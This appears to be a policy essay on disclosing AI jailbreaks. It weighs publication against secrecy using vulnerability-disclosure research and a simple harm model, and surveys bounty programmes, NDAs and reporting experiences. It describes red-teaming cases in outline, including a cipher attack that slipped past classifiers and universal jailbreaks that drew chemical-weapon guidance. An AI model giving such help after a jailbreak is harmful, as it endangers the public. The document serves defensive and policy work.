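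Researchers could also compare published attacks with similar ones that only the provider knows about. Suppose A₀ and A₁ are the average success rates of the published attacks before and after a certain period, and B₀ and B₁ are the rates for the unpublished ones. The estimated effect of publication is

(A₀ − A₁) − (B₀ − B₁)

If the success rate of published attacks fell from 60% to 20% and that of unpublished attacks fell from 60% to 35%, general improvements and private reporting would account for 25 points of the 40-point drop and publication for the other 15. The comparison would be misleading if researchers kept their most dangerous attacks secret, because a provider would probably fix those first whether or not anyone published them.

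Choosing at random which attacks to publish first would avoid that bias. A team with 40 similar, fairly harmless jailbreaks could report them all privately, publish a random half after 30 days and the rest after 90, and test the models every week. Even this might underestimate the effect of publication, since a fix for a published jailbreak could also block some of the unpublished ones. The experiment also could not measure how providers would respond to an attack too dangerous to include.

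A provider could run a simpler experiment on its own classifiers. It could train one version on every attack it knows about and another without the attacks it learned from publications, then have testers who know the design attack both. The difference would show how much the published attacks had improved the classifier, but not whether publication was necessary, because the finders could have given the provider the same examples in private. Smaller providers are a better test of whether publication is necessary, since finders often don't think to warn them. Zou and colleagues named four companies they had told in advance, and every other developer had to learn about the attack from the paper.

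## When publication does more good than harm

Since the early 2000s, lawyers and economists have studied when publishing a software flaw improves security. Whether publishing a jailbreak does more good than harm depends mostly on how many attackers would have had the method anyway and how soon someone can block it.

### Loose lips and open source

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counselor for privacy in the Clinton administration, argued in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that two seemingly contradictory slogans are each right in their own setting. Programmers say that there is no security through obscurity, while Americans in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. Swire told the settings apart by asking how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

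| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Swire thought secrecy worked best against a first attack. An earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but survivors remember where it is and tell their friends. Attackers can easily probe most computer systems again and again, so they soon find the hidden defences. A defender can regain some surprise by replacing those defences at unpredictable times. A hidden camera stays useful for longer, because an intruder may never find out that it was there.

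A hosted model has both a live classifier and offline monitoring. Attackers can learn something about what the classifier blocks from every refusal, but offline monitoring gives them no immediate response to learn from.

Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many third-party users, when nobody can tell the defenders without also telling the attackers, and when no one has the authority to put defences in place. A jailbreak that works on one company's hosted model meets none of these conditions. The company can install the fix for everyone, and the finder can write to it privately. Swire's reasoning therefore favours telling only that company. It favours publication more if the method works on dozens of models, including some from small developers the finder wouldn't think to contact.

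In Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the security writer Adam Shostack praised Swire's paper but doubted that anyone could measure one of its main variables, how much attackers learn from each attack. A defender who underestimates this will trust a secret that attackers have nearly worked out. Shostack also thought Swire had overstated what supporters of disclosure must assume. In his view, they need to believe only that attackers already know enough, not that they know everything. Swire replied that if attackers do know enough, there is less reason to withhold information. Attackers probably do know enough about a model with hundreds of working jailbreaks, because an attacker needs only one.

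Fitzgerald (2004), in *Re*, agreed that secrecy and disclosure both have a place, but complained that Swire had oversimplified both camps. On the Full Disclosure mailing list, Aitel (2004) rejected Swire's comparison with physical security altogether, since people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. This objection applies only partly to hosted models, because the provider has a record of every exchange, though it still has to recognise which ones were jailbreaks.

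Swire also warned that companies with monopoly power tend to hide more than is good for society. His follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the wish to stop attackers from the wish to beat competitors. An AI provider that asks a researcher to stay silent may have both motives, since a published jailbreak embarrasses the provider even if criminals never use it.

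### Whether software's habits suit AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed their views on publication from computer security without checking whether those views suited AI. In February 2019 OpenAI had held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, replied that researchers needed such tools to guard against them. Two master's students at Brown University built their own copy to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them.

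Shevlane and Dafoe answered that a software flaw usually has a cheap and complete fix, which the vendor can distribute within weeks, whereas AI misuse often exploits social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The habit of recognising people by their voices is hard to change. Software that detects fake speech might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases.

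They also argue that publication most helps attackers of middling ability, whom they describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". The most capable attackers can discover a method themselves, and the least capable can't use it even after reading about it. But almost anyone can use a jailbreak prompt that is ready to copy, so publishing one helps less capable attackers too.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that researchers may as well publish because another team soon will, since every team could say this. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is reasonable for research groups, which can agree on a common practice, but it is less useful when anonymous hobbyists are about to post the same jailbreak, since they won't follow the agreement.

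Shevlane and Dafoe's paper is mostly about AI as a tool for attacking society, whereas a jailbreak attacks the AI model first. The analogy with software therefore fits jailbreaks better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Under its framework, the case for disclosure is stronger when someone can impose a solution centrally, as a website's owner can, and an AI provider can do the same. But disclosure helps less if the weakness is fundamental to the system, and many jailbreaks exploit a model's basic ability to follow instructions.

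Shevlane and Dafoe add that large technology companies are well placed to discover weaknesses themselves, so publication may tell them little. FAR.AI's leaderboard supports this, since Google and xAI already had information about the techniques that worked on their models. Publication could have helped with those models only by putting pressure on the companies.

### How software vendors responded

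The best measurement of that pressure comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010). The paper combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that collected reports of software flaws, to compare how quickly vendors released patches with and without public disclosure. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw nearly 2.5 times as likely to do so on any given day. If the daily chance stays constant, a flaw that would take an average of 100 days to patch in private would take about 40 once public.

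Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so a researcher's blog post may have less influence on them than an official advisory.

The result held up when Arora and colleagues checked it against a second public dataset, but the raw data are less clear. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 went unpatched and presented the curve as a challenge to the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. A raw plot can mislead if published flaws differ from privately reported ones. For example, if researchers keep the most severe flaws private, vendors will patch those faster simply because they are severe.

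The same multiplier might not apply to jailbreaks. Software vendors risked losing customers whose own computers were exposed, whereas the victims of a jailbroken model are mostly strangers to the provider. The time saved also depends on how quickly the provider would have acted without publicity. If it would have retrained its classifier within five days of a private report, as OpenAI did after Dropbox's, a 2.5-fold speed-up saves three days. If it would have left the report unread for a year, the same speed-up saves more than seven months. Publicity therefore helps most against a neglectful provider, as long as that provider cares about publicity.

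The 2010 study also treats the release of a patch as the end of the matter, which for a jailbreak it often isn't.

### How attackers responded

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured attacks using honeypots, which are computers that researchers connect to the internet only to attract attackers. The study recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it to 328 randomly chosen flaws.

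On average, patched flaws drew more attacks than unpatched flaws, whether secret or public. When the team allowed for the passage of time, attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. Patching a public flaw reduced attacks, though they slowly rose again later. Patching an unpublished flaw caused a spike in attacks, followed by a gradual decline.

The fall after publication is encouraging for supporters of openness, but it is based on only 38 secret flaws in the first period and five in the last. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

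The reason for the fall matters more for jailbreaks. In the team's economic model, an attacker who launches k attacks expects to gain

ρ · k · n · (1 − θ)

where ρ is the value of each success, n is the fraction of systems with the flaw, and θ is the fraction of users who have installed the patch. Publication tells more attackers about the flaw, but it also prompts users to take precautions, which lowers n. People who might be harmed by a jailbroken model have no such precautions to take. Until the provider acts, the attack works as well as it did before publication, so there is no reason to expect the number of attacks to fall.

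Patching should be safer for an AI provider than for a software vendor. Attackers can study a software patch to find the flaw it fixed, but an AI provider doesn't release its new classifier.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), compared flaws that researchers disclosed fully with flaws they disclosed only to a limited group. With full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems, and the first attack was likely to come sooner. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers concentrated their attacks earlier in the flaw's life and then moved on.

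For a hosted model, publicity that moves attacks earlier would do harm even if the total number of attempts stayed the same, because more of them would come before the fix and succeed. An attack on software can succeed long after the patch is released because some users haven't installed it, but a jailbreak attempt fails after a complete fix.

Eric Rescorla doubted that disclosure had much benefit to offset these costs. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, he found no clear evidence that years of finding and fixing flaws had left software with fewer of them. If the number of flaws is practically endless, fixing one barely hinders attackers. This is a serious objection to publishing individual jailbreaks, since some models have so many. It is weaker when a provider can use one jailbreak to block similar ones, as Peng and colleagues did by training a classifier on imitations.

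### A simple model of harm

Suppose that a jailbreak does harm at rate a per day while only independent finders have it, and at the higher rate b once it is public. The harm stops when the provider fixes it. Immediate publication beats silence when

b × (days to fix after publication) < a × (days to fix under silence)

Publication does more good than harm if it speeds up the fix by a larger factor than it speeds up the harm. This table uses invented numbers to compare two values of a, with b set at 10.

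| What the finder does | Total harm if a = 1 | Total harm if a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays silent; the provider finds and fixes it after 400 days | 400 | 40 |
| Publishes at once; the provider fixes it in 20 days | 200 | 200 |
| Reports it privately; the provider fixes it in 30 days | 30 | 3 |
| Reports it privately, is ignored for 90 days, then publishes; the provider fixes it 20 days later | 290 | 209 |

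Publication makes the fix arrive 20 times as fast in both columns. When a is 1, it makes harm accumulate only ten times as fast and does better than silence. When a is 0.1, it makes harm accumulate 100 times as fast and does much worse than silence. The value of a depends on how easily other people find the method, so publishing can be right for a simple trick and wrong for an intricate attack.

A private report does the least harm in both columns if the provider acts on it. The decision is harder if the provider has done nothing by day 90. With a at 1, publishing will cause another 200 units of harm and waiting for the provider to find the problem will cause 310, so the researcher should publish. With a at 0.1, publishing will still cause 200 but waiting will cause only 31, so carrying out the threat to publish would do more harm than leaving the jailbreak unpublished.

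A researcher who never publishes after a missed deadline gives providers little reason to take the deadline seriously. It is useful here to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe do, what the whole field should do. Suppose that, without a deadline, half of all reports lead to a fix in 30 days and the rest in 400. When a is 1, a 90-day deadline reduces the average harm from 215 to 160 even if no provider acts faster because of it. When a is 0.1, the average harm without a deadline is 21.5, and a deadline reduces it only if the share of prompt fixes rises above about 91%. A fixed deadline is therefore a much safer rule for methods that others will find anyway.

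An earlier economic analysis by Arora, Telang and Xu reached a compatible conclusion about software. They found that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was best for society, and that a well-chosen deadline could push vendors to patch in time. In counterterrorism, Shapiro and Siegel's *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (2010) examined when governments should share information that terrorists could use. According to Shevlane and Dafoe's summary, they thought the decision depended on whether attackers were likely to know the information already and whether the government could use openness to find and fix weaknesses. These two factors correspond roughly to *a* and the time to fix.

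The sum also has to include every provider whose model is vulnerable, because one slow company can make publication a bad idea even when another responds well. Suppose the method works equally well on two companies' models, a is 1, and after publication one company takes 20 days and the other takes 200. The total harm is then 200 plus 2,000 with publication, compared with 800 with silence.

The model leaves out publication's benefits to research, and it treats b as constant although interest in a new jailbreak may fade. Nobody has measured either rate for a real jailbreak, so the model can't settle a particular case, but it does show which facts the two sides would need to argue about.

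### When no fix exists

If the provider can't fix the jailbreak, publication doesn't end the harm any sooner. For example, if the provider retires the model after 400 days and a is 1, the total harm is 400 with silence and 4,000 with publication.

A partial fix may not be enough to make publication less harmful than silence. If the provider responds to publication with a filter on day 20 that stops 90% of the harm, the total harm is 580, with 200 before the filter and 380 afterwards. The filter has to stop about 95% before publication does better than silence. Peng and colleagues measured a 93.6% reduction against unseen variants, which would fall slightly short, with a total of 443. Their 99.6% reduction for familiar strategies would bring the total down to about 215, so publication can be right if attackers copy the published method but wrong if they vary it.

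Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar problem with locks. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He wrote that no simple countermeasure was completely effective short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing flaws was normal in his field, computer security, but locks could not be fixed by sending out a patch, as software can.

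Building owners did have an expensive remedy, and AI providers usually have one too. They can limit the model to vetted customers, remove the feature that the attack uses or switch the model off, though it took a US government order to get Fable 5 switched off. "No fix" often means that every fix would lose the provider too much business. Publication might help customers and governments to demand such a fix, but the finder could also tell a government privately, which would put pressure on the provider without giving attackers the method.

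### Whether attackers use published jailbreaks

The case for secrecy assumes that b is much larger than a. That requires malicious people to read about jailbreaks and use them, and there is little public evidence that they do.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also say that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Both claims are second-hand and appear in an article that argues for better reporting channels. The article doesn't describe the methods or where the attackers got them.

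If the reports are accurate, they show that dangerous people want jailbreaks, but not that publication supplied them. Boko Haram's trainers could have copied prompts from a public forum or found something that worked by trial and error. Training also spreads a method without publication. Shevlane and Dafoe list such sharing among attackers separately, because it makes one attacker's discovery available to many others. In the model, this sharing raises *a*, which weakens the case for secrecy.

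The forum collection assembled by Shen and colleagues shows that hundreds of people posted jailbreaks where anyone could copy them, but not how many of those who copied them meant harm, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

Providers could learn much more from their logs. After a researcher publishes a prompt, a provider could search for close copies from before and after publication, and count how many accounts used them for seriously harmful requests. The earlier count would give a rough value for a, and the later one for b. Staff would have to exclude researchers and curious users, who also try out new jailbreaks. The search would miss attackers who reworded the prompt or used someone else's model. Even so, it would be about as informative as the honeypots were for software, and the provider already has the data.

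Until someone publishes such figures, the 2015 software study is the best reason to believe that publicity attracts attackers. It is reasonable to assume that b exceeds a for most jailbreaks, but saying that b is ten or 100 times as large would be a guess.

### Biological and chemical weapons

An average rate of harm suits common crimes that each do limited damage, such as fraud. But a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction might do nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000 and kill thousands of people in the other. This possibility doesn't by itself favour secrecy, because if the greater damage multiplies both a and b by a million, the comparison between publication and silence stays the same. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly say that greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure, whether good or bad.

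The assumption that harm stops at the fix is a bigger problem. An attacker who has saved the model's answers still has them after the provider blocks the jailbreak. With a universal jailbreak, a program could collect hundreds of answers in an afternoon. The harm then depends more on how many people get the method before the fix than on how long each of them has it. Suppose each person who gets it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack. The chance of at least one attack is about 0.1% if ten people get the method and about 39% if 5,000 do. In the second case, a fix on day 20 may come too late to reduce the chance much.

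The gap between a and b may also be wider than it is for cyberattacks. A criminal who can write exploits can probably learn to write jailbreaks, but someone with laboratory training and violent intentions may have no particular skill with language models. Such a person would be in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, able to use a jailbreak but not to find one.

Publication offers defenders little in return. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help build a better bunker. A jailbreak prompt also doesn't help a hospital or a vaccine maker. Only those who run or defend the vulnerable models can act on it directly, and the finder can send it to them privately. Even Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want much more disclosure than companies now allow, say that a powerful jailbreak is unsafe to post openly,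 because bad actors could use it to gather dangerous information before the provider patches it.

If the provider ignores the report, staying silent is also dangerous, because a malicious person may find the same method. The researcher can instead publish only part of what they know. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish warning about a problem from sharing the ideas needed to solve it. A researcher could announce that a named model gives detailed help with chemical weapons, have an independent expert confirm it, and keep the method private. Attackers would still learn which model to try, so this makes most sense after a private warning has failed. If the provider then fixes the problem, the researcher can describe the general idea behind the method, but should first check that it no longer works on other companies' models.

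## Where a researcher can report an attack, and on what terms

How a researcher can report a jailbreak, and on what terms, depends on the company and the subject of the jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biology jailbreaks but require the finder to keep quiet about them. Anthropic also accepts cyber jailbreaks of one model on much freer terms, but doesn't pay for them. Google, Meta and xAI, which is now called SpaceXAI, exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties.

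### Two biology bounties

Researchers have to apply to join Anthropic's biology bounty. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), those who are accepted receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a test version with the same model and classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced product. They can report jailbreaks at any time through HackerOne. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the resulting answers are, which it judges at its sole discretion using an internal rubric.

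All participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without Anthropic's consent they may not disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed, or discuss the questions, the classifiers or the models. Anthropic, however, may indefinitely use, share or publish whatever participants submit.

Anthropic also wants the programme to be the central legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public. But it pays only for new ones, so someone who notices a working jailbreak on a forum has to apply, wait and sign an NDA to report it through the programme, and probably won't be paid.

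In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. OpenAI said the programme would start with GPT-5.6 and continue with later models, and that it would tell participants about changes in scope. At the end of October, the programme's public page still did not mention Astra, so an outsider with a biology jailbreak for that model could not tell whether it would qualify.

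The public terms of the previous round, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, give a better idea of what OpenAI's NDA covers. Testers had to find one prompt that would get answers to five biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, with no exception for submissions that OpenAI rejected.

Both programmes cover only biology. A jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical or nuclear weapons doesn't qualify unless it also gets the model to answer the biology questions.

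### Freer terms for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic launched its cyber jailbreak programme on 30 June, the day the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. In late November, Anthropic was still inviting submissions about Fable 5 for its own review.

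| | Anthropic, biology | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $35,000 | $50,000 | None |
| What the finder may publish | No jailbreak without consent, even after a fix | Nothing, under the terms of the GPT-5.5 round | The findings, once Anthropic has agreed the timing |
| Telling other affected providers | Legally unclear | Legally unclear | Allowed |
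| Who judges severity | Anthropic, by an unpublished rubric | OpenAI, by an unpublished rubric | Anthropic, which has published a draft scale |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, which fits the timing. After the government's order, Anthropic badly needed to show that it could handle reports of cyber jailbreaks, but it had not faced the same pressure over biology.

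There is also a safety argument for treating biology more strictly, since fixing a model doesn't remove instructions that an attacker has already saved. That could justify keeping working prompts and harmful answers secret for many years, but not leaving testers unsure whether they may warn Google that the same method works on Gemini. Google could block the method without revealing it to the public.

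### Jailbreaks that fit no programme

A finder who doesn't get into a biology bounty, or doesn't want to sign the NDA, can still write to the provider. Anthropic gives two email addresses for this. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which mainly covers ordinary security flaws, directs jailbreak reports to the user safety team. The rules of its general bug bounty, as of May 2026, put jailbreaks out of scope but give another address for them. In both documents, Anthropic asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem and doesn't promise payment for a jailbreak.

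In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems alongside its older one for security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It offered to pay for prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time, but not for jailbreaks. It said it might reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. The second condition is hard for a jailbreak to meet, because the remedy is often a classifier update that blocks only some of the variants.

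Google has paid more than $430,000 for reports about its AI products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, but it doesn't pay for jailbreaks. One of its reasons is that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it, so harm to other users is hard to assess. Google also rewards only the first person to report a bug, and it has trouble deciding when two jailbreaks are the same.

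These are reasonable objections to paying, but Google could accept unpaid reports without settling who came first, as Anthropic does for cyber jailbreaks. Instead it relies on the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, the thumbs-down button gave no acknowledgement or way to follow up. A separate form for reporting unlawful content carried a warning that submitting it did not guarantee action.

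xAI sends jailbreak reports to a safety email address and product flaws to HackerOne. Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Because jailbreaks fall outside these companies' bounties, the bounties set no rules for publishing them, passing them on or grading them. A finder gives up less by reporting to xAI than by joining a biology bounty, but gets no commitment in return.

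### What happened to the people who reported

In the spring of 2026, Thomas Rivasseau of McGill University reported the same jailbreak to three companies. He had found that some models would converse in a code that their classifiers did not recognise as harmful. His September paper, *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026), describes how each company responded.

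| Company | Route | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emails to the user safety address in April and on 20 May, then messages to individual researchers | No meaningful feedback from the official address; one researcher replied and promised to pass on a detailed report |
| OpenAI | Online form on 20 May | Replies within days; staff asked no payment or agreement that he mentions, and passed the findings to the responsible teams |
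| Google | Two reports through Gemini's feedback tool on 20 May | None |

Rivasseau says he found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. By 7 May the company had listed its second address in the rules of a bounty that excludes jailbreaks, so he had little reason to look there. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days. Apparently it either doesn't apply that promise to jailbreaks or failed to keep it in this case.

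His report may still have had an effect. He had told Anthropic's researcher that the easiest way to stop the attack was to make the model reason before it answered. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model that does not let customers switch reasoning off. Rivasseau would like to think his report contributed, but he doesn't know. By 5 June he had also noticed that Google's model was giving shorter and less harmful answers to the attack, but again he hadn't heard whether anyone had acted on his report.

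This silence makes an embargo difficult to manage. A researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the provider is working on a fix, has finished one or never opened the email. Rivasseau waited at least 104 days after his reports of 20 May before he published, a little longer than the usual 90 days. He described the method but withheld his code pending suitable defences at the companies. He had to choose the date and the amount of detail with almost no help from two of the three companies.

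Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with xAI. In October 2025 he emailed its safety address about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots of several extremely harmful answers and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. xAI may have investigated without telling him, but FAR.AI was still finding universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons in Grok 4.5 in July 2026.

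Personal contacts seem to matter a lot. Rivasseau got a useful reply from Anthropic only after looking up researchers' addresses in their papers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have also had to approach people they know inside companies to get attention for their findings. A hobbyist who doesn't know anyone at these companies, or doesn't read research papers, is much less likely to reach the right team.

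Two researchers' experiences don't show how often providers ignore reports. People whose reports went smoothly have less reason to write about them, and those in the biology bounties aren't allowed to describe what happened. The companies could publish the number of jailbreak reports they receive and the median time to a first reply, neither of which would help an attacker.

Understaffing is the simplest explanation for the silence, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies also fear liability. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid recording risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A provider that replies "we have confirmed your jailbreak" has created such a record. They also mention OpenAI's brief support for a bill limiting liability. The motive is plausible, but neither that support nor the unanswered emails show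 that fear of liability kept any particular company from replying.

### Legal protection for testers

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks the provider's usage policy, because the tester has to ask for harmful material. In software security, companies deal with this problem through a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules.

Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research carried out under its disclosure policy, but this promise may not cover jailbreaks because the policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". In the same policy, Anthropic invites people to report jailbreaks, which they can rarely find without such testing. A cautious lawyer would probably advise a researcher not to rely on the promise. Anthropic alone also decides whether someone acted in good faith.

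OpenAI was clearer about this in the 2024 rules for its security bounty. It would not pay for model problems and directed people to a separate form, but it explicitly extended its safe harbour to research on these problems. A researcher could therefore report a jailbreak with legal protection and without joining a private programme. The other companies could easily copy this, since it doesn't commit them to paying anyone or accepting any particular finding.

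Even a clear safe-harbour promise not to sue doesn't stop a provider from closing the tester's account, and it doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. Automated tests like AISI's would get many ordinary accounts banned long before producing a result. Anthropic avoids this problem in its biology bounty by giving participants a version of the model for authorised attacks. Other researchers would need a similar arrangement, perhaps a registered account that the provider watches closely but doesn't ban for probing.

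Anthropic's conditions also make it hard to set a publication deadline. The company asks finders to mention any plans to publish and to wait for its written notice before publishing, but its policy sets no date by which it must give that notice. To qualify for the safe harbour, a report must be "unconditional" and must not involve threats. A finder who writes "I will publish in 90 days" is following normal practice in software security, but Anthropic could treat the sentence as a condition.

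Anthropic gives other companies less time. When it uses Claude to find flaws in other people's software, it aims to follow the industry's standard 90-day deadline, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. A software flaw is usually easier to fix than a jailbreak, so Anthropic could reasonably ask for more time on its own models, but it has less excuse for setting no limit at all.

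### What silence protects

Providers want secrecy mainly because a published jailbreak can help attackers before a fix exists. Anthropic says it coordinates publication to prevent harm to its services, its customers and others. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's shared body, says in its *AI-Cyber Workstream* that experts review all the material it produces on AI and cyber threats before release, because such material can create security risks.

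NDAs have other legitimate uses. Anthropic gives testers a list of dangerous questions and sometimes shows them unreleased classifiers. If a tester published the questions, Anthropic could no longer use them for a fair test, since a classifier might learn to block those questions and miss similar ones. Attackers would also learn which topics the company considers most dangerous.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that premature publication could cause serious harm, but they object to secrecy that continues after a company has fixed the flaw. They think the current agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Customers and governments can't find out how often testers succeed or how long companies take to respond. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, sees no reason for researchers to accept such terms just to tell a company about its own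 faults, particularly if it might not pay them.

Their criticism is convincing about keeping secret that someone found a jailbreak and how long the provider took to fix it. It is weaker about keeping the method secret, because variants may still work after a fix, which gives Anthropic a reason to withhold some methods even then. But Anthropic could let a tester say, "I found a universal biology jailbreak in March and Anthropic blocked it in April."

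The NDAs may also deter good testers. Payments in Anthropic's first bounty worked out at about $20 an hour. A skilled security researcher could usually earn more elsewhere, so many participants were presumably interested in the challenge or the credit. An NDA removes most of the credit. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 round, critics on the Hacker News forum complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One person interested in the subject said that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

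According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, many people who find jailbreaks post them on the social network X instead of reporting them. If so, an agreement meant to keep attacks secret can lead to their publication, because it doesn't bind people who refuse to sign it. The size of this effect is unknown. Some of those people would probably post their jailbreaks under any terms, because they enjoy the attention.

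The critics have interests of their own. Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks and would benefit from better pay, more credit and more freedom to publish. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for governments and for companies including OpenAI, and a new body that hired outside experts to check jailbreaks might well hire FAR.AI. The companies' own pages confirm the main terms of the NDAs the critics describe. The critics' claim that companies play down the severity of jailbreaks deserves more caution, because testers have a matching incentive to exaggerate it.

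### Selling early access

Some organisations charge for access to attacks that have been discovered but not yet published. 0DIN collects reports of jailbreaks from outside researchers, shares them with the vendors of the affected models and eventually publishes some of them. In March 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 61 public reports and 601 hidden ones. It offered paying customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the hidden reports and said vendors were already using them to fix their systems.

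Early access can help defenders. A bank that runs a chatbot on someone else's model can't retrain the model, but it can filter its customers' messages if it knows what to look for. The affected companies also have the reports that 0DIN sells.

But this arrangement gives up some of the protection that secrecy is supposed to provide. Any customer could leak an attack, and a malicious one could use it directly, so much of the remaining protection depends on how carefully 0DIN checks its customers.

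0DIN also has a commercial reason to delay publication, because customers would not pay for early access to something they could soon read for free. A delay of hundreds of days is well beyond the usual 90. It may still be right for a jailbreak that nobody can fix, but a seller of early access has a conflict of interest in making that decision. A fairer arrangement would limit customers' early access to a fixed period that starts when the vendor receives the report.

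### Embargoes that end

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise between permanent silence and immediate publication. NDAs would continue to cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or an agreed period had passed. They could also inform governments and any other company whose model was vulnerable. Each provider would publish its standard for a severe jailbreak, and an independent expert would hear appeals.

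This arrangement is better than the current biology NDAs. A general description gives the finder some credit and tells other researchers what kind of weakness to study, while still leaving an attacker some work to do. It gives less protection against simple attacks, which a reader could reproduce from a one-sentence description, so the agreement would need someone to judge how much detail is safe.

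They also want bounties to run all year instead of for a month or two. Both biology programmes now do, so year-round bounties are missing mostly in other subjects. Anthropic's cyber programme already allows coordinated publication and reports to other companies. Extending those terms to biology would mainly require Anthropic to be willing, rather than to devise something new, though it would have to add a rule for withholding dangerous prompts.

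Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models has to work out how to report it to each company, accept different terms and explain the attack repeatedly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would receive a report once and pass it to every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would check submitters' identities, assess severity with outside specialists, set the embargo and help the finder publish afterwards. Participating companies would fund the rewards.

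Parts of such a system already exist.

| Arrangement | Status | Use for jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement | In force among member companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Companies can exchange findings, but outsiders don't know how often they do |
| FLARE-AI | Released in July 2026, at an early stage | Researchers can send reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process |
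| US government clearing house | Set up on paper by an executive order of 2 June 2026 | Not clear that it will accept jailbreaks |
| Independent jailbreak clearing house | Proposed | Would handle reports, grading, embargoes and rewards together |

The Forum's agreement could let companies warn each other about attacks when NDAs stop testers from doing so. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty may not be free to tell OpenAI about a jailbreak, but Anthropic is, because the bounty's terms let it share what participants submit. The participant has to trust Anthropic to do so, and a company outside the Forum may never hear about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

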